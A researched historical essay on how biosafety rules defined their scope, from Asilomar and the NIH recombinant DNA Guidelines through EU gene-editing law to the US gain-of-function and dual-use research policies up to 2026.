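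The organisers also limited what the meeting would discuss. They knew that many participants worried about biological weapons, but South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that the organisers excluded the topic because they expected it to provoke alarm. The reason they gave was that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered it. The convention did not take effect until a month after the meeting, and the Soviet Union, a signatory, secretly ran a large weapons programme for years afterwards. The meeting also set aside the ethics of altering human genes and the question of who would own and profit from engineered organisms.

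With those topics gone, the remaining problem was accidental escape from a laboratory, which molecular biologists could reasonably hope to solve themselves. The Asilomar Conference's summary statement concluded that most of the work should resume, with containment matched to the estimated risk. It sorted experiments into four levels, from minimal to high. Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature required only ordinary precautions, such as wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench. Inserting random fragments of DNA from mammals or birds required a more secure laboratory and bacteria that could barely survive outside it.

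Such weakened bacteria also explain the largest change from the Berg letter. In 1974 the committee had asked everyone to stop joining animal-virus DNA to plasmids. Seven months later, the participants were willing to allow it in a moderate-risk laboratory if the host bacteria were unlikely to survive outside it. They still wanted scientists to defer a shorter list of experiments: copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of any recombinant culture that could make a harmful product. They warned that serious problems might arise when industry, medicine and agriculture used the technique on a large scale, but made few specific proposals for such use.

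The historian Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's legacy is its approach to scientific self-regulation rather than its particular rules. People who want AI developers to govern themselves now commonly use the meeting as a model. In 1975, though, the rules were more urgent because laboratories were waiting to restart.

### The NIH definition

On 23 June 1976, NIH director Donald Fredrickson issued the first official Guidelines. A press release, NIH (1976), described them as stricter than Asilomar's recommendations. The Guidelines defined recombinant DNA as molecules made of different DNA segments "joined together in cell-free systems" that can infect some host cell and replicate in it.

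That definition excluded molecules that could not replicate and anything that formed inside a living cell. It therefore did not cover crossing two plants, fusing cells, exposing seeds to radiation or letting bacteria exchange plasmids by themselves. A microbiologist could use those older methods to move a gene for antibiotic resistance from one bacterium to another without coming under the Guidelines.

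The definition also left out dangerous viruses in their natural state. Fredrickson acknowledged that the new requirements for experiments with animal viruses were mostly stricter than the conditions in many laboratories that studied the same viruses whole. A scientist might therefore need a maximum-security laboratory to put part of a virus into a weakened bacterium, while a colleague grew the complete virus on an open bench. The extra caution was there because a gut bacterium might carry viral genes to new places, but it made the rules depend more on the novelty of the experiment than on the known danger of the material.

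The Guidelines combined two kinds of containment. Physical containment had four levels:

- P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory.
- P2 added safety cabinets for certain operations, such as those that produce a fine spray.
- P3 kept air flowing inwards through the whole laboratory.
- P4 confined all experiments to airtight cabinets, where scientists worked through built-in gloves.

Biological containment had three levels, named after *E. coli* K-12, a strain that laboratories had grown for decades. EK1 used ordinary K-12, with approved plasmids or viruses to carry the DNA. EK2 used a further weakened version, for instance one that needed nutrients rarely found in nature and died in sunlight or bile. Laboratory tests had to show that no more than about one cell in 100 million could maintain the new DNA outside the special conditions the strain needed. EK3 was an EK2 system that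 had also passed tests in animals or other natural surroundings.

The source of the DNA largely determined which combination a scientist needed. The table gives the main 1976 requirements for K-12. Except for the animal virus entry, they apply to "shotgun" experiments, which insert DNA fragments without first identifying their genes.

| Source of the DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Monkeys, apes and humans | P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2 |
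| Other mammals and birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Frogs, fish and other cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2, or P3 with EK2 if the species makes a potent toxin |
| Most plants | P2 with EK1 |
| Low-hazard bacteria that naturally swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |
| All or part of an animal virus | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |

The ranking was based on the assumptions that tissue from a close relative of humans was more likely to contain viruses that could infect people, and that a bacterium that made a protein similar to a human one might disturb the body if it escaped. Fredrickson considered the concern about viruses more concrete. For that reason, the Guidelines specified less containment for DNA from embryos, which are less likely to carry such viruses.

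The Guidelines let scientists choose between P3 with EK3 and P4 with EK2, but no EK3 system existed and NIH's committee had only just certified the first EK2 system, so some permitted experiments had to wait. The Guidelines also prohibited some experiments, including work with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens and any deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment.

The Guidelines used the source of the DNA as a proxy for hazard, but better information could replace it. Once a scientist had isolated a fragment, studied it thoroughly and shown that it contained no harmful genes, the work could move to a P1 or P2 laboratory with EK1 bacteria. Critics asked how anyone would show this. NIH's advisory committee admitted that the wording was unavoidably vague, and the funding agency had to approve each fragment before a laboratory could relax its precautions.

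The Guidelines bound NIH's own laboratories and the scientists it funded. Other federal agencies soon adopted them, but a company that spent its own money did not have to follow them. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject, some of which would have extended the rules to industry, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. NIH later let companies register voluntarily. By 1983, Talbot counted 51 that had registered their safety committees. Firms had also voluntarily sought approval to make insulin and growth hormone in cultures above the 10-litre limit.

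Voluntary compliance seems to have worked fairly well, perhaps because companies feared that Congress would otherwise act. Still, binding rules could cover an experiment at a university but not the same experiment at a company.

### Cambridge asks who decides

On the day Fredrickson released the Guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on recombinant DNA. Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory, and some of its own biologists opposed the plan. Mayor Alfred Vellucci asked why scientists in Washington and California should decide what risks the city's residents ran. The council called for a six-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and appointed a board of residents to study the issue.

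The board included a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, a nurse, an engineer, a physician and a social worker. According to Talbot, none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony. In January 1977 they recommended allowing the research under the NIH Guidelines with a few added restrictions. The council agreed the next month.

The board left the scientists' boundary largely unchanged but changed the authority behind it. A city ordinance could bind everyone in the city, whoever funded the work, so it covered companies that NIH could not regulate. Princeton, Berkeley and several other places also made the Guidelines mandatory, as did the states of New York and Maryland.

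Sheldon Krimsky, who taught urban policy at Tufts University, sat on the board and later wrote a history of the controversy, *Genetic Alchemy* (1982). He saw the episode as evidence that ordinary citizens could learn the technical issues well enough to make a sensible decision. Fredrickson remembered these years as an angry struggle that threatened the freedom science needed. Both can be right, since the residents' decision was moderate but the months of uncertainty hurt the laboratories.

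NIH's advisory committee began with scientists alone. In December 1978 it grew to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes, the environment or public health. Local safety committees had to include at least two members of the surrounding community with no ties to the institution.

### How most experiments left the rules

The broader committee took over just as the rules began to loosen. On 22 December 1978 NIH issued a major revision that lowered the containment for most experiments and exempted some completely. The exempt classes included DNA outside any organism or virus, DNA from a bacterium that scientists returned to the same kind of bacterium, and DNA from species already known to exchange genes. These experiments used the same technique as before but created little that could not arise in nature.

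The revision also set up a procedure for further changes. Anyone could propose one, NIH would publish it for comment, and the committee would vote in public. It made changes about every three months from then on. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a report for the US Congress, records the main steps for K-12, which served as the host in about 80% of all studies:

- In January 1980 NIH lowered the physical containment for many K-12 experiments, and many scientists no longer had to send it details of their work.
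- In November 1980 it lowered containment requirements again and simplified the notification procedures further.
- In July 1981 it exempted K-12 experiments, along with those in a few other hosts.

The K-12 exemption did not cover some experiments, such as those involving genes for potent toxins, DNA from dangerous pathogens, or large cultures. Somewhat less than 80% of experiments therefore became exempt under it, though other exemptions added to the total. Within about five years, the rules went from covering nearly all NIH-funded recombinant work to covering a minority of it.

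In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the Berg letter, and the biologist Allan Campbell proposed turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code. After months of competing drafts, the committee voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 for a version by the microbiologist Susan Gottesman that kept the Guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding but replaced the bans with prior review. That June the committee declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop weapons because it considered the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention broad enough.

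NIH had several reasons to relax the rules. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. That year biologists also discovered that the genes of animals and plants often contain long interruptions, which bacteria cannot remove. A random piece of human DNA was therefore less likely to make a working protein in *E. coli* than NIH had assumed in its 1976 Guidelines.

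The most direct test used polyoma, a virus that infects mice so readily that even tiny doses leave detectable antibodies. Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues at NIH put the virus's complete DNA into weakened K-12 bacteria, working in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. They fed the living bacteria to some mice and injected others, then looked for signs of infection, which should have appeared if the bacteria had released working virus.

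The team published its results in *Science* in 1979, and they were mostly reassuring. Mice that received bacteria carrying the viral DNA in a plasmid did not become infected. Purified plasmid DNA with a single copy of the viral DNA also did not infect mice unless the researchers first cut the viral DNA out. But injecting DNA with two copies joined end to end, from which a complete viral ring can form, infected some mice, though far less efficiently than the virus itself.

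Most of the committee took this as evidence that putting viral DNA into K-12 made it safer. In *Nature* that year, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon objected that the positive results showed a possible new route of infection, and that one virus in one bacterial strain could not represent every hazard. They were right about the experiment's limits, but its results still mattered a good deal because the team had chosen a virus that should have revealed a problem easily, and most of the work at the time used that same bacterial strain. Rowe's position was more awkward, since he had also served on the committee that recommended changes to the rules.

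NIH granted the 1978 exemptions before the polyoma results appeared, so those exemptions depended mainly on expert judgement. Krimsky describes how later accounts broadened the Falmouth consensus. The experts had agreed that K-12 itself would not become an epidemic germ, but that did not settle whether it could pass its new genes to hardier bacteria in the gut.

The historian Susan Wright gives politics a larger role. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, a history of the rise and fall of the controls in the United States and Britain, Wright (2016) attributes their fall partly to pressure for deregulation and fear of losing a new industry to foreign competitors.

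This explains the speed of the retreat better than the laboratory results do, but it does not show that the exemptions were mistaken. By 1983, scientists in thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant DNA clones, and Talbot reported that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. Much of the early work took place under containment, which weakens that record as evidence, but the record became steadily more convincing as containment was relaxed.

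### Regulating the method or the product

Laboratory containment stopped being an option once scientists wanted to use engineered organisms outdoors. Steven Lindow, a plant pathologist at the University of California, Berkeley, had altered a common leaf bacterium by removing a gene that helps frost form, hoping to protect crops. NIH approved a field trial in 1983, but a lawsuit delayed it, and the release did not happen until 1987. Bacteria that naturally lacked the gene already lived on plants, and NIH's rules did not cover spraying them on a field.

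Critics of regulating the method argue that two organisms with the same DNA pose the same risk, even if people made them by different methods. A rule based on method restricts only one of them. It also misses harm from older techniques such as conventional breeding, which can produce a potato with too much natural toxin.

Defenders of a method-based rule can reply that officials know the method before anyone has tested the organism. A new technique can also make changes that breeders never could, and work much faster, so past experience may be a poor guide. Some shoppers want to know how companies produced their food, whatever a risk assessment concludes.

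On 26 June 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which mainly favored regulating products according to what they were rather than how they were made. It proposed no new law for genetic engineering. Agencies would use existing laws, so the Food and Drug Administration would assess an engineered drug as a drug and the Environmental Protection Agency would assess an engineered pesticide as a pesticide.

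In practice, coverage still depended partly on how an organism was made. Under the chemicals law, the framework treated a microbe as new if it combined genes from different genera (groups of related species). From 1987 the Department of Agriculture's rules covered plants that developers had genetically engineered using DNA from a plant pest, often the bacterium that carried new genes into the cells. A developer who produced the same trait without that DNA could avoid the rules. In 2016 the department concluded on this basis that it did not need to regulate a mushroom gene-edited to brown more slowly.

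NIH kept its method-based definition for laboratory research, but chemistry was overtaking it. By the 2000s companies were selling DNA to order, and a scientist could have a machine build a sequence without joining natural segments at all. In March 2013 NIH extended the Guidelines to synthetic nucleic acids, meaning DNA, RNA and similar molecules that people make chemically. To avoid covering every short strand that a laboratory ordered for routine tests, it exempted molecules that could not replicate, were not designed to insert themselves into a cell's DNA and did not produce a potent toxin. The wider definition thus came with an exemption based on what the molecule could do. (Separate rules for research on dangerous pathogens grew up alongside the Guidelines after 2001.)

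### Europe's line for gene editing

The European Union based its rules on the method used to alter an organism. Directive 2001/18, which governs the release of genetically modified organisms (GMOs), applies to organisms whose genetic material people have altered in ways that don't occur through mating or natural recombination. It lists which techniques count as genetic modification and which don't. An annex exempts mutagenesis, in which breeders use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations and keep the useful ones. Breeders had done this for decades, and the preamble refers to the long safety record of such methods.

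Gene editing did not fit that list well. Tools such as CRISPR, described in 2012, let a breeder change DNA at a chosen place, sometimes without adding anything from another species. The French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and other groups argued that the resulting plants were GMOs. On 25 July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover organisms made with mutagenesis techniques that had appeared or mostly developed since the directive was adopted.

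If one wheat breeder deletes five letters of DNA with CRISPR and another finds a plant with exactly the same deletion after irradiating thousands of seeds, only the edited wheat needs authorisation as a GMO under the ruling. An inspector could not tell the two apart from samples. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) gives this problem as one reason for changing the law. It refers to a 2023 report by Europe's GMO laboratories, which found that no analytical method could distinguish products with identical DNA by how they were made.

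EU lawmakers adopted that regulation on 17 June 2026. It covers plants produced by targeted mutagenesis, which changes DNA at a chosen place, or cisgenesis, which inserts genetic material that conventional breeders could already have used. It then divides the plants by the genetic changes that result.

A category 1 plant could also have occurred naturally or come from conventional breeding. To qualify, it must stay within limits on the size and number of its changes. The limit on the total number is proportional to the plant's number of genome copies, so wheat, with six, can have about three times as many changes as barley, with two. Once an authority confirms that a plant meets the criteria, the GMO rules no longer apply to it or its products. All other plants from these techniques are category 2 and remain under an adapted version of the GMO rules.

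Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* describes the law as a shift in focus from how plants are made to their final genetic makeup. That is true of the test that separates the two categories, which even disregards foreign DNA that a developer used temporarily and then removed. But whether a developer has to take the test still depends on the method, since conventional breeders never have to prove that a new plant is equivalent to anything.

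Lawmakers also made exceptions based on a plant's purpose. A plant intended to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticidal substance cannot enter category 1, however small the change to its DNA. According to the regulation, herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds or heavier spraying "regardless of the breeding technique". That is a good reason to watch all such crops, but a conventionally bred plant with the same tolerance, and the same risk of resistant weeds, still needs no GMO authorisation.

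Animals, fungi and microorganisms remain under the older rules because, lawmakers said, scientists know less about editing them. In *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) list the lack of a route for farm animals and microorganisms among the reform's limitations. Opponents thought the reform went too far, and said in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) that Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

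The wheat with the CRISPR deletion legally remains a GMO until the new regulation applies. According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and officials still have to write the detailed rules for confirming category 1 status.

| Version | What it took in | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Berg letter, 1974 | New antibiotic resistance or toxin genes in bacteria; animal-virus DNA joined to self-copying DNA | Most other recombinant work, with a warning about animal DNA |
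| Asilomar statement, 1975 | Recombinant DNA work in general, at four risk levels, with a few experiments deferred | Biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes |
| NIH Guidelines, 1976 | DNA joined outside cells and able to replicate, in NIH-funded work | Privately funded work; organisms from older methods |
| NIH revision, 1978 | The same technique, mostly with less containment | Classes that NIH considered lowest in hazard, such as DNA from species that already exchange genes |
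| NIH revisions, 1981–82 | Mainly less familiar hosts, dangerous pathogens, potent toxins and large cultures | Most work in K-12, the host in about 80% of studies |
| US framework, 1986 | Products that existing laws on drugs, food, pesticides, chemicals and plants could cover | Any separate law for genetic engineering |
| EU directive, 2001 | Organisms from listed techniques of genetic modification | Conventional breeding and mutagenesis |
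| NIH revision, 2013 | Synthetic as well as recombinant nucleic acids | Synthetic molecules that cannot replicate, are not designed to enter a cell's DNA and make no potent toxin |
| EU court ruling, 2018 | Organisms from newer mutagenesis techniques, including gene editing | Older mutagenesis with a long safety record |
| EU regulation, 2026 (applies from 2028) | Category 2 plants, including edited plants with intended herbicide tolerance, under adapted GMO rules | Category 1 plants, which leave the GMO rules; animals, fungi and microorganisms, which stay under the older ones |

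## Dual-use biology: which experiments counted as dangerous

The NIH Guidelines mainly addressed accidents with one technique. In the autumn of 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, killing five people, and officials began to worry more about deliberate misuse. Much biology is "dual-use", because a finding that helps one scientist design a vaccine may help someone else defeat it. Since the attacks, the US government has defined the most dangerous research in at least six ways, which differ in the organisms and effects they cover and in how bad the consequences would have to be.

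### Seven experiments of concern

The first influential list came from the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. A committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink wrote its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, better known as the Fink report. The committee wanted experts to review seven classes of "experiments of concern" before scientists began them. These were experiments that would:

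- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a microbe resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent (able to cause worse disease), or make a harmless microbe virulent
- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change which species a pathogen can infect
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection
- help someone turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon

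Each class describes an effect rather than an organism, so the classes covered surprises such as one that Australian scientists had reported in 2001. They wanted to control pests by making mice infertile, but their altered mousepox virus killed mice, including some vaccinated ones. Mousepox doesn't infect people, so a list of dangerous human diseases wouldn't have included it, but the result worried biologists because smallpox is a close relative.

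Read literally, the seven classes also cover a lot of ordinary medical research. The second class, for example, includes growing resistant bacteria to learn why a drug fails. In 2007 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the government had created on the Fink committee's advice, proposed a narrower category called "dual-use research of concern" (DURC). It covered research whose results others could directly misapply to threaten public health, crops, animals or the environment. The word "directly" excludes most basic research, which would help an attacker only after much more work. But the board could only advise, and the government did not turn the definition into a general policy until after a dispute over influenza.

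### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 bird flu had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), but it rarely passed between people. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on altered viruses that could pass between ferrets through the air. Flu researchers use ferrets because the animals catch and spread influenza much as people do.

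In December 2011 the advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the teams' general conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The next month flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments and eventually extended it to a year.

On 30 March 2012 the board reversed its advice. It voted unanimously for publishing a revised version of Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the main contents of Fouchier's. The board said that the revised papers did not seem to contain anything that would immediately enable misuse, and that new evidence suggested knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains in nature. It also said that Fouchier had made clear that ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it, and that nobody had found a workable way to give the missing details only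 to scientists who needed them.

Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained afterwards that the organisers had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce that result. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The board still considered these experiments of concern, since both teams had clearly made a virus spread more easily between mammals. But its members revised their estimates of how much the papers would help an attacker and how much they would help public health. By then the viruses already existed, and withholding a paper does not prevent a laboratory accident. To influence which experiments took place, the government needed a definition that officials could apply before the work began.

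### Fifteen agents and seven effects

The government issued such a definition on 29 March 2012, the day before the board's reversal. The policy required federal agencies to search the research they funded for projects that involved at least one of 15 listed agents and toxins and that scientists expected to produce at least one of seven listed effects. If officials judged that the results of such a project could be directly misapplied, they classified it as DURC and arranged precautions.

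The viral agents were Ebola, Marburg, both forms of smallpox, highly pathogenic bird flu, the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, and two viruses that cause cattle diseases, foot-and-mouth and rinderpest. The others were the bacteria that cause anthrax, plague, tularaemia, glanders and melioidosis, along with botulinum toxin and the bacteria that make it. The policy's seven effects were close to the Fink committee's classes, but left out weaponisation and added making a population more susceptible to an agent and recreating an extinct agent.

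Three invented projects show how the two conditions worked together.

| Project | Listed agent? | Listed effect? | Reviewed as possible DURC? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Make the MERS virus spread more easily between mammals | No | Yes | No |
| Compare natural Ebola samples from two outbreaks | Yes | No | No |

MERS, a coronavirus disease first identified in 2012, kills about a third of the people known to have caught it, so the second project might well have been as dangerous as the first. SARS, a related disease that killed about a tenth of known patients in 2002 and 2003, was not on the list either. Even the mousepox experiment would have escaped review in a federally funded American laboratory, because mousepox was not one of the 15 agents.

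The advantage of the list was certainty. A microbiologist could check it in a minute, and laboratories that worked on unlisted organisms had nothing more to do. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the government soon supplemented the list with two more documents on risky work, released in February 2013. One set up a special funding review for projects likely to make H5N1 spread between mammals through the air. The other proposed that universities screen their own research, a requirement that took effect in 2015.

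### The 2014 funding pause

In 2014 several US government laboratories had safety lapses, including one in which staff may have been exposed to live anthrax. That October the White House stopped new federal funding for some "gain-of-function" studies while it reassessed their risks and benefits. The term can cover any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, but the pause applied only to work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses cause worse disease or spread more easily between mammals through the air.

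The boundary therefore included SARS and MERS for the first time but excluded Ebola and anthrax, which the 2012 policy covered. The government asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily, whoever funded it. Newsday's *White House halts funding for flu virus experiments* reported that studies of natural viruses could continue unless scientists could reasonably expect them to produce the same effects.

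NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered, according to the Congressional Research Service. Francis Collins, then NIH director, said in December 2017 that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that the agency had since allowed ten to resume, five on influenza and five on MERS.

Some of the MERS work shows why exceptions were necessary. Ordinary mice don't get ill from MERS, so scientists were trying to adapt the virus to mice to test drugs and vaccines. This met the wording of the pause because it makes the virus more harmful to a mammal. The definition used harm to mammals as a proxy for harm to humans, which worked poorly in this case because a virus better suited to mice is not necessarily more dangerous to people.

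### The 2017 framework and its three reviews

On 19 December 2017 NIH lifted the pause, and its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services, published a framework to replace it. The framework covered projects that scientists could reasonably expect to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", and it did not list specific organisms. To qualify, a pathogen had to be likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death in many of those it infected. It also had to have been made more transmissible or more virulent.

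This corrected the main fault of the 2012 list. The department would now review projects intended to make MERS, or a virus that nobody had thought to list, spread easily among people. The framework explicitly exempted collecting and sequencing viruses for surveillance, and developing vaccines, including growing the fast-multiplying strains that manufacturers use. It also did not cover natural pathogens, however dangerous.

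The drawback was that someone had to predict the result of an experiment before deciding whether to review it. In the first four years, officials sent only three projects to the department's review committee. Supporters of the system could say that very few scientists were doing such work, while critics could say that the definition was too narrow or that the staff who screened proposals were too reluctant to refer them. It is impossible to tell from the number alone who was right, because the department did not publish how many borderline projects its agencies had considered but not referred. No other federal department set up such a review.

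COVID-19 exposed another problem with the framework, which covered only pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent. A virus that kills 1% of the people it infects but reaches a billion would cause 10 million deaths, while one that kills 60% but reaches only 10,000 would cause 6,000. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that the government's advisers wanted to extend reviews beyond pathogens with high fatality rates for this reason.

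### Was the Wuhan research "gain-of-function"?

In 2014 NIH began funding a study of bat coronaviruses by the EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, which carried out part of the work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The researchers made hybrids of bat coronaviruses and found that the hybrids could infect human cells. After the COVID-19 pandemic began, people argued over whether these experiments were gain-of-function research.

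Rand Paul, a Republican senator, and scientists such as Richard Ebright of Rutgers University used the ordinary meaning of "gain of function". They argued that the researchers had combined parts of animal viruses into new ones that could infect human cells, and might reasonably have expected some to be more dangerous. They said the 2014 pause should have stopped the work and the 2017 framework should have required a review. Anthony Fauci, who ran NIH's infectious disease institute, and others used the narrower definitions in those policies. Defenders of the work pointed out that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the hybrids had not gained that ability.

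NIH had considered the question in 2016, when its managers referred the proposed experiments to an internal committee, according to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* by U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns against such research. NIH then decided that the pause did not apply, because it did not expect the hybrids to be more harmful to mammals than the viruses they came from. It told the researchers to stop if any hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original.

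In October 2021 NIH told Congress that mice infected with one of the hybrids had become sicker than mice infected with the original virus. The agency called the result unexpected and maintained that the 2017 framework had not applied, because nobody had shown that these bat viruses could infect people.

| Definition | Why critics said yes | Why NIH said no |
|---|---|---|
| Any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability | The hybrids were new viruses, and one made mice sicker | NIH did not regulate work on this basis |
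| 2014 pause: likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals | The researchers should have expected that some hybrids of SARS-like viruses might be worse | Staff did not expect any hybrid to be worse than the original |
| 2017 framework: likely to create an enhanced pathogen able to cause a pandemic | Relatives of SARS might be able to cause one | Nobody had shown that the original viruses could infect people |

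In May 2024, Lawrence Tabak, NIH's principal deputy director, told a House subcommittee that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan in the generic sense of the term, but that the work was not the kind its rules covered.

NIH's reading of its rules was defensible, because both policies depended on what scientists expected beforehand. But the limit on growth weakens its case, since it shows that staff thought some gain was possible. The critics' strongest argument is therefore about the rules themselves. A definition based on expected results may exclude an experiment whose result nobody can confidently predict, which is when outside review would be most useful. None of this shows where the pandemic came from. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) notes that the bat viruses in the funded studies were only distantly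 related to the one that causes COVID-19.

A different ambiguity, over what to compare a new virus with, was central to a dispute at Boston University in October 2022. Scientists there had made a hybrid of the original COVID-19 virus and the Omicron variant. Among mice unusually vulnerable to the disease, the original strain killed all, the hybrid killed 80% and Omicron killed none. The hybrid was therefore less virulent than the original strain but more virulent than Omicron. NIH rebuked the university for not asking permission, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022), but the university maintained that it had not needed to ask.

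### The 2024 policy

In May 2024 the White House replaced its separate policies on dual-use research of concern (DURC) and pandemic pathogens with a single policy, due to take effect a year later. The new policy divided the research it covered into two categories and mostly avoided the phrase "gain of function", which the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health described as somewhat vague.

Category 1 updated the 2012 test. A project still had to involve a listed agent and a listed effect, but both lists were longer. The agents now included every organism and toxin on the government's "select agent" list. Laboratories that held these already had to follow security rules. Universities and the funding agency would review projects that met the test. COGR, an association of research universities, complained that the policy "vastly expands" what universities would have to check.

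Category 2 covered "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" and added a review by the agency's parent department. The new definition required a pathogen likely to cause "moderate to severe disease and/or mortality", a lower standard than in 2017. A virus that, like COVID, combined rapid spread with fairly low fatality could now qualify. Experiments that increased transmissibility or virulence could count, and so could those that made existing immunity less effective. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) wrote that work on extinct pathogens would get the closest scrutiny.

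The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had called for tighter rules since the H5N1 dispute, gave the policy an A minus. He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects. The policy also left out most privately funded research. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated in a 2023 study, cited by the Congressional Research Service, that the private sector did about a quarter of all American research on human pathogens.

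### The 2025 order and the tuberculosis grants

The 2024 policy barely took effect. On 5 May 2025, the day before its start date, President Trump signed an executive order on "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order covered research on any infectious agent or toxin that could have "significant societal consequences" and involved at least one of seven outcomes, which were much like the effects listed in 2012. It required agencies to stop funding such work in countries such as China, and to suspend it elsewhere until a new policy was ready.

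Two days later, NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* that the order's definitions replaced its version of the 2024 policy and that it would no longer accept new applications for such work. In June it ordered the researchers it funded to search their projects for anything that met the definition. The University of Maine told its staff they had until 30 June.

By late July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis, 12 of which NIH had flagged under the outcome that covers resistance to treatment. Most of the suspended tuberculosis studies used common techniques to find out how the bacterium resists antibiotics, survives treatment or evades the immune system, and in some, researchers were trying to weaken it. The group cites a *Washington Post* report that NIH's reviewers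 had judged nearly a dozen of the tuberculosis studies safe, but that Matthew Memoli, a senior NIH official, overruled the reviewers.

The group has an obvious interest in these grants, but its count agrees with later reporting that about half of the paused projects concerned tuberculosis. The disease killed over a million people in 2023, but it spreads slowly, doctors can usually cure it, and resistant strains already circulate among patients. A tuberculosis study would have been outside the 2012 list and very unlikely to meet the 2017 test for a pandemic pathogen. The 2025 order covered such studies because resistance was one of the seven outcomes and officials took a broad view of the consequences.

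The American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Leads Letter on Federal Biosecurity & Biosafety Policy* objected that the suspensions included research "long recognized as essential to public health". Lipsitch cautiously supported tighter rules, but other experts feared that the order's wording was vague enough to stop useful, low-risk studies.

### The 2026 policy

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaces the 2024 policy and the earlier rules on dual-use research of concern (DURC) and pandemic pathogens. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. Earlier policies required reviews or temporarily paused funding, whereas this one bans federal funding for any research that meets the definition.

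The definition again has two parts. A project must seek, achieve or have a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are nearly the same as the effects listed 14 years earlier in the 2012 policy. They include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct agent. A footnote adds mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules, which might evade the defences of living things.

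The policy no longer has a list of agents. It applies to any microorganism that can cause disease or other harm in a living thing, or can spoil food, water or equipment. Bread mould qualifies, and making it hardier would meet the first part of the test because greater stability is a listed outcome. That experiment would escape the ban only because its consequences would be trivial. The policy's scope is therefore limited almost entirely by the second part of the test, which concerns how serious the consequences would be. The policy gives examples such as a surge in patients that overwhelms hospitals, or lost trade in an important crop, but sets no figure for either.

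The word "achieve" closes the gap that the Wuhan dispute exposed, because a dangerous result now counts even if nobody expected it. A researcher who gets such a result must stop work at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. If the researcher fails to recognise or report it, the government can withdraw current funding and refuse new life-science grants for up to five years.

The policy has a separate category for work that might produce one of these results. Work falls in this category only if experts think the outcome has a "non-trivial likelihood." A new independent board must review the work before an agency can fund it, to make sure it does not meet the definition of banned research. The policy does not define where a non-trivial likelihood becomes a substantial risk, although that threshold determines whether a project is reviewed or banned.

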